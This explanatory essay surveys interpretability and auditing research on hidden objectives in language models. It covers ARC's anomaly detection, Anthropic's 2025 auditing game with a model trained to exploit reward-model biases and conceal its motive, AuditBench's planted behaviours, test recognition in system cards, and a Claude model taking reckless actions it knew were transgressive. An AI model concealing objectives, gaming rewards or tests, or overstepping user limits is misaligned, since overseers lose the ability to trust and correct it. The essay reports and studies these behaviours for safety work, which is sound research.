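ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that, to reach error ε in a network with n units in each layer, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² and the best new method takes time proportional to n/ε². For a fixed number of layers, the new method must therefore be faster once the layers are wide enough. In tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It often took longer to run, though, because ARC hadn't done much to optimise the program.

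ARC's method had an even greater advantage over sampling for rare events. Sampling a million inputs reveals very little about an event with a probability well below one in a million. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's method could sometimes estimate a probability of one in 100 million to within 30%.

This result is the strongest evidence that anyone can estimate rare failures from a network's weights. But a network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can't have a hidden objective. The method works because the values inside such a network stay close to a bell curve, and it tracks only the simplest deviations from that curve. Training can make much more complicated deviations important. ARC suspects the method could use advice, updated at each step of training, to select which deviations to track, but it doesn't yet know how to produce this advice. ARC compares its result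 to the base case of a proof by induction and expects the inductive step to be much harder.

Even for random networks, ARC's method also hasn't matched sampling when the number of layers grows in proportion to their width. ARC used the method to train one small network to imitate another, which worked, but no better than ordinary training.

The trained models ARC is trying to explain are tiny compared with a commercial assistant. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters each. The inputs to a real assistant come from people, so no formula describes them. ARC would learn about these inputs from samples. It reasons that nobody has optimised the world's data to fool it, whereas training may have shaped a model to fool it.

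### Flagging inputs an explanation doesn't cover

If a program could catch each failure as it happened, a developer might not need to know how often the model will fail. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes that researchers explain why the model behaves as it does on a trusted set of inputs. A program would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's behaviour on each new input. If it doesn't, the developer could block the output or shut the model down.

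ARC's example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault with a diamond in it. In the trusted data, the cameras always show the diamond because it is there. If a thief later plans to replace the diamond with a fake, the model may predict the same picture for a different reason, and an ordinary check of the output would not detect the problem.

This would make it possible to tell when an input falls outside the domain of an approximate explanation. In the threshold network with a hidden trigger, a check on A and B passes even when the trigger reverses the answer. A working anomaly detector would detect that the answer no longer depended on A and B in the usual way. ARC suggested planting a similar backdoor in a model and testing whether a program could recognise the inputs that set it off. ARC expected recognising these inputs to be far easier than finding a backdoor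 without seeing one of them.

ARC also hoped to catch deceptive alignment. Throughout training, a scheming model would keep deciding to answer honestly, though its answers would vary with what it believes about each question. That decision would change when it turned on its developers. Matolcsi replies in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* that the reason for its behavior might count as the same in both cases, since the model would always be doing whatever helped it gain power.

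He also expects many false alarms. Suppose a thief attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI guarding it defeats them with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing in the trusted data resembles this. A definition of "the usual reason" broad enough to allow this defense might also allow tampering with the cameras.

Nobody can settle this disagreement until someone defines "the usual reason" precisely. The 2026 overview says that no one has stated the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture or found serious evidence that it works. Its author couldn't explain how the method would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could either. Most of this work is on hold while ARC studies why models perform well.

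### Whether a search for explanations would find scheming

All of these plans require finding the explanation. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* calls this a natural candidate for the main technical risk. The explanation could be as long as the model's list of weights, and people would not have to understand it. ARC hopes that a program could build it during training, using about as much compute as training the model. In theory, though, a network's weights could be so thoroughly obfuscated that inspecting them would reveal nothing beyond what its inputs and outputs show.

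Matolcsi's main objection is about which facts the program would try to explain. A model learns many facts, and some have explanations that it never learned. For example, it might learn that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search for the best explanation could waste time rediscovering gravity. But if the program is allowed to leave some facts unexplained, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", it might also leave "the model behaves well when asked to" unexplained.

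Ordinary training avoids this problem because it rewards whatever improves the model's predictions. Matolcsi argued that the same reward can't guide a search for scheming. A scheming model behaves well during training, so explaining its scheming needn't help account for its performance or make the explanation simpler. The search would have to explain the scheming every time while ignoring everything else that doesn't affect performance, and he saw no way to design one that did.

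A researcher who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC no longer wants a program that decides which of a model's behaviours deserve an explanation. It now wants one explanation of all the structure that training puts into the model, which would include any machinery for scheming, whether or not that machinery improved performance. The explanation would leave out details with no structure, which the estimator could work out when they were needed to answer a question.

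The program would accept only facts about the data without further explanation, and would prefer simple ones, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the program would have to derive it from the model's workings or leave it out.

The reply answers the objection as Matolcsi put it, but makes the goal much more demanding. ARC now needs a nearly complete explanation, as Greenblatt did, although people no longer need to be able to read it. The researcher accepted that this makes the plan look more ambitious and moves the difficulty to its earlier steps. When Matolcsi left ARC, he put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, and he recalled his colleagues usually giving it 10–20%. He said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond to the researcher's update in detail.

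ARC has at least identified a test that its plan could fail. The researcher thought that if the plan failed, it would probably also fail on networks trained on fully defined tasks, such as running computer programs, where no facts about the outside world complicate the explanation.

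## What partial explanations have found in audits

Nobody can yet put a useful upper bound on how often a large model acts on a hidden objective, so auditors have to look for the objective itself. Researchers test how much partial explanations help by planting objectives or unwanted behaviours in models and counting how often auditors find them.

### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes an exercise in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective, and four teams who knew nothing about its training investigated the model. Google DeepMind found the exercise instructive despite its doubts about the planted documents.

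The objective concerned reward models, which score an assistant's answers. Companies train assistants partly by adjusting them to get higher scores. A reward model learns to imitate human judgement but sometimes gets it wrong, so an assistant could learn to exploit its mistakes. The researchers invented 52 such mistakes, including giving high scores to any recipe with chocolate in it, even one for an omelette.

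Anthropic researchers trained Claude on generated documents that presented as real 52 mistakes in which reward models favour particular behaviours, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited mistakes it had not been trained to exploit. The behaviours have nothing in common except the claim that reward models favour them, so the researchers concluded that the model had a general objective of scoring well with reward models. At first it readily admitted this. The researchers then trained it never to give the real reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

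Only three of the four teams could search a representative sample of the training data. After a period of open-ended investigation, the researchers told every team about one of the 52 behaviours. To win, a team had to trace that behaviour to mistakes in reward models and list the other behaviours with the same cause.

All three teams with the data succeeded, and the team without it failed. The decisive step was finding the few documents that described the mistakes. A team could then read the full list in those documents or prompt the model for all the information it had about biases in reward models.

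The teams had other clues. The model gave many odd answers in ordinary conversation, and it rated its own sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. When auditors started its answer with text that looked like private notes, it sometimes continued with a reminder not to mention reward models.

Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since this was one experiment with four teams. The game was also easier than many real audits would be, because the auditors knew something was wrong with the model, they eventually received an example of it, and a small set of documents explained everything.

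### What the sparse autoencoder contributed

The most successful team used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). One researcher gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. To see what these features responded to, the researcher read the training text that activated them most strongly, and within 90 minutes found the documents about reward models.

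The result surprised Anthropic at first because the SAE seemed to have extracted information that the model contained but would not output. In a follow-up study of eight auditing techniques, the researchers tested a simpler explanation. The prompt and the documents were both about AI systems with unintended behaviour, so a search engine that ranks text by similarity of meaning might connect them without using the model's internals. When the researchers searched the training data this way with the same sentence, it worked just as well, so the clue behind the fastest win was available without an SAE.

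The SAE had an advantage when the auditor started from a symptom, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for that recipe only finds more recipes, but some of the features active while the model writes it are about biases in reward models. The researchers switched these features on and off and found that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The search engine can find a suspicious document but can't show that the document affects what the model writes. Changing an SAE's features can test whether they have such an effect. This is a small faithfulness test of one claim about one behaviour, and an SAE can pass it despite a large error term.

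The follow-up study also covered a technique that needs no access to the model's internals. The researchers had trained the model to keep its objective secret when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. When they made it write both sides, the simulated user sometimes asked directly about the cause of the odd behaviour.

Anthropic concluded that its work doesn't yet show whether interpretability is valuable for audits in practice.

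### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test on 56 models. Each was a copy of Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B, trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, show up in almost any conversation. Others appear only in particular situations. One model praises everything Anthropic's researchers show it but treats other users normally, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

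The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on transcripts of an assistant showing the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents about fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it.

Many of the models then described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. The milder method trained a model on examples in which its confessions had been rewritten. The harsher method also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the harsher method reduced the share of test prompts that drew a confession from about 51% to about 2% for models trained on documents, and from about 9% to 1% for models trained on transcripts.

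Each of the 56 models had one of 14 behaviours, planted in one of two ways, and was kept from confessing it in one of two ways. The auditor was an autonomous AI agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also had one extra tool. At the end of each audit it submitted ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. Each model was audited 16 times in each configuration, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

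| What the agent could use | How often it found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Letting the model continue plain text, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 58.0% |
| Making the model write the user's messages, with prompts from an auxiliary model | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's answer, with help from an auxiliary model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the auxiliary model | 34.5–35.0% |
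| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't look inside the network. They don't help the agent when it has to write the prompts itself, which suggests that the benefit comes from how the agent uses them. The agent never tried having the model continue plain text in two-thirds of the audits where it could. When it could write the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have used anyway. The auxiliary model writes and runs a varied set of prompts and gives the agent the results, so the agent sees many unusual outputs without having to work out how to get them.

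Most of the benefit came in audits of models trained on documents, which learned their behaviour in a way that resembles continuing plain text. With the auxiliary model's help, the agent found the behaviour in 86.6% of these audits under the milder training against confession and 82.6% under the harsher training. The gains were modest for models trained on transcripts, and largely disappeared when those models had also had the harsher training.

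### Where tools for reading internals helped

The agent tried five tools that use a model's internal state. One was an SAE that Goodfire had trained. Another showed which words the model seemed to be heading towards at a middle layer. The third, an activation oracle, was a language model trained to describe activations in plain words. The other two were steering vectors, one meant to make the model more honest and the other to make it confess.

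These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training. They made little difference on models that had learned from transcripts, where the rate stayed around 34%. On models with the harsher training, the agent did slightly worse with the tools than with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts.

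Behaviour learned from documents may be easier to detect because the documents describe it in words. This could leave the model with a concept that an internal tool can identify, while a transcript only shows an assistant acting in a certain way. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite earlier work in which simple interpretability methods revealed what some models had learned from such documents.

SAEs helped most with a document-trained model that criticises proposals to regulate AI. With chat alone, the agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits. With the SAE, it succeeded in 8, because the active features included several about AI governance and criticism of government. The agent then asked about different kinds of policy until it found that the model criticised only AI regulation.

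The agent used the features only to decide what to ask, and the evidence came from the model's answers. The activation oracle led to 14 successes out of 16, although its descriptions are just another model's interpretation of the activations. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15.

None of the internal tools helped the agent discover that the model flatters Anthropic's researchers. But when the model wrote users' messages, some of the users it invented claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent compared how the model treated them with how it treated staff from other companies, and found the flattery in 15 of 16 audits of the model trained on documents and 14 of 16 audits of the one trained on transcripts.

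The SAE tool was at a disadvantage in cases like this because it recorded features on only 50 general prompts. A feature that activates when someone mentions Anthropic would be missing from the list unless one of those prompts brought it up. A program also discarded parts of the text where the active features had no common theme, treating them as probable noise. AuditBench tested only one SAE, so its results can't show whether a more faithful one would have found more.

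Prompting isn't always enough for an audit. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which auditors who could see only outputs failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

### Why accurate evidence often didn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool without the agent, by asking a language model whether the tool's output contained enough information to reveal the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but didn't improve the agent's success rate, a pattern the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

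One reason was that the agent neglected useful tools, as it did with plain text. Another was that tools distracted it from better ideas. Petri tests models in simulated situations, mostly opportunities for sabotage. An agent that read Petri's summaries questioned the model roughly a third as often as one that could only chat with it. In half of the audits, it used those questions to follow up suspicions raised in the summaries, such as that the model wanted to preserve itself.

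This changed which behaviours it found. It identified a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 using chat alone.

Steering a model towards honesty caused a worse problem, because the model often confessed to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

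An auditing agent can misinterpret good evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The SAE revealed closely related features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and usually missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy.

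A more faithful SAE probably wouldn't have solved the programming case, since the agent already had the relevant features but couldn't interpret them. A human auditor or a stronger model might have done better with the same features. An auditor's success rate with a tool therefore depends on both how much of the model the tool explains and how well the auditor uses it.

### Interpretability evidence about released models

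Developers publish a system card with a major new model, describing its capabilities, the tests they ran and the risks they found. Anthropic has used interpretability in its cards mainly to assess whether a model knows it is being tested and whether it understands that its actions are wrong, neither of which behaviour alone can settle.

Anthropic extended the work on test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6. When it suppressed the internal patterns associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour became modestly more common, mostly helping with misuse and obeying harmful instructions from an operator. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from Anthropic. The model may behave worse with real users than in tests, or it may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks like a test, in which case it would notice this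 in real use too and refuse as usual. He thought it shouldn't be very hard to find out which is right.

As with the steering vector for Sonnet 4.5, choosing between the explanations requires knowing what the suppressed patterns represent. Suppressing them also caused a clearer drop in the model's remarks about being tested than in its unstated awareness of being tested.

Anthropic trained an SAE on a middle layer of Claude Mythos Preview. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the methods, lists features with labels such as "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". To decide which features mattered for a response, Anthropic used gradient attribution, which estimates how much a tiny change in a feature would change the output.

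Gradient attribution and suppression both check whether something inside the model influences its behaviour. They don't measure how much of the computation remains unexplained or confirm that a feature's label is correct. A feature labelled "avoiding suspicion" might track the model's own plan to avoid suspicion, or just text about someone behaving suspiciously.

Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while trying to do what a user wanted. Anthropic's interpretability analyses, reported in the model's system card, indicate that the model was aware these actions were transgressive as it took them. If these analyses are right, training the model to recognise reckless actions wouldn't be enough to prevent them, because it already recognises them.

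### How much weight the risk conclusions give it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" and refers readers to a separate risk report for the argument. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the company's automated behavioural audit as the most comprehensive alignment test it runs. The audit puts the model in thousands of simulated situations and judges what it does. Opus 5.5 had the best results of any model so far, though Anthropic acknowledges that its testing has limits.

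Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives four arguments for thinking that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed:

- Experience with earlier Claude models suggests that it is unlikely.
- Experience with training processes designed to produce misaligned models suggests that it is somewhat unlikely.
- The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have caused it.
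- The alignment assessment makes it unlikely.

Interpretability contributes mainly through the alignment assessment, which also includes behavioural tests. The assessment alone supports only "unlikely", and Anthropic needs the other arguments to reach "very unlikely". The report also argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, and that monitoring would probably catch much of what they might try. A failure of interpretability would weaken the overall argument but not invalidate it.

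For misalignment that appears only in certain situations, such as when a hidden trigger is present, the report argues that the expected harm is low, rather than that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. Its stated limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that this kind of misalignment is harder to find and more harmful than expected.

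Anthropic's risk ratings have changed for reasons other than what it found inside a network. Its *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (2026) rates the risk from that model as very low, and its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) repeats that rating for Claude Fable 5. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to low. It said that recent incidents involving its models in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain.

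Outside checks are only partial. Before Opus 5.5 was released, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested whether the model could speed up AI research but did not try to assess its alignment (METR, 2026). According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR has also questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report while agreeing that the risk is low.

Anthropic has no formula that turns audit results into a rating. Its staff gather a lot of data and then make a judgement. thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively accepted the "low" rating for the later Claude Mythos 5.2 but called such assessments "a function of vibes". To calculate a rating, staff would first need to estimate how often the tests would detect a problem if there was one.

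### Why finding a problem is easier than clearing a model

Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of models like the one under audit have a hidden objective. The audit detects 60% of these objectives and also gives a false alarm on 5% of the other models. For 10,000 such models, the results would be:

| | Audit raises an alarm | Audit finds nothing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objective | 300 | 200 | 500 |
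| No hidden objective | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |

The audit raises an alarm on 775 models, of which 300 have a hidden objective, so an alarm raises the probability of a hidden objective from 5% to about 39%. The audit finds nothing in the other 9,225 models, but 200 of them have a hidden objective, so a clean result lowers the probability only to about 2.2%.

Auditors can investigate an alarm that has a 39% chance of being right, though the alarm alone doesn't establish a problem. They can change the suspicious features, look for their source in the training data, and write prompts on which the objective should change the model's behavior. If this follow-up confirmed 80% of real objectives and 1% of false alarms, it would confirm 240 real objectives and about 5 false alarms among the 775 flagged models. A confirmed case would then have about a 98% chance of being real.

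A clean result offers nothing similar to check. How reassuring it is depends on the detection rate:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − detection rate) / (1 − false alarm rate)

In the example, the multiplier is 0.40/0.95, or about 0.42. With a detection rate of 99%, the audit would miss only 5 of the 500 hidden objectives, and a clean result would lower the probability of a hidden objective to about 0.06%. Eliminating false alarms instead would make every alarm correct but would hardly improve a clean result, which would still leave a probability of about 2.1%.

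Greenblatt and the other sceptics expected interpretability to reduce the odds by a factor of ten at most. An audit with a 5% false alarm rate would need a detection rate of about 90% to achieve that reduction. A second method with the same error rates as the first would lower the 2.2% to about 0.9%, but only if the two methods' mistakes were independent.

Detection rates varied widely in AuditBench. On document-trained models with the milder training, the best tool found 86.6% of the behaviours. On transcript-trained models with the harsher training, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 points. Using these two rates in the example, a clean result lowers the 5% to 0.7% in the first case but only to 4.1% in the second.

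Both figures use the false alarm rate from the example, because AuditBench can't be used to measure one. Every model in it has a planted behaviour, and the agent isn't penalised for nine wrong guesses if the tenth is right. An agent that made ten accusations against every harmless model could score well on the benchmark and still be useless for deciding which models to release.

### Whether rates from planted objectives carry over

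The AuditBench results are a reason for caution because the same 14 behaviours became much easier or harder to find depending on how the researchers had trained the models. Nobody knows which kind of training best resembles the way a hidden objective would arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore recommend testing tools on many kinds of model, and warn that a benchmark with only one kind could create false confidence.

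All of these models may be too easy to audit because they learned their behaviour from a short, separate round of training. Earlier work found that such training changes a small and interpretable part of what a model represents. An objective that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely through the network, so there might be no single feature to find, and no small set of documents like the one that decided the 2025 game.

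The planted behaviours also differ from the ones that matter most. Flattery appears in almost every conversation, so an auditor gets many chances to notice it. An audit for scheming would have to create a situation that the model treated as a real opportunity. The training against confession doesn't make up for this, because it taught the models to withhold one piece of information when asked, but not to recognise an audit and behave well until it ended.

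Real detection rates could also be higher. The agent in AuditBench was a small model with a limited budget, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better use of the tools would improve its results. A developer can also give auditors months instead of 90 minutes, along with its training records, which proved crucial in the 2025 game. But a developer can't estimate a detection rate for its own models by averaging these advantages and disadvantages, because nobody has measured the size of any of them for objectives that weren't planted.
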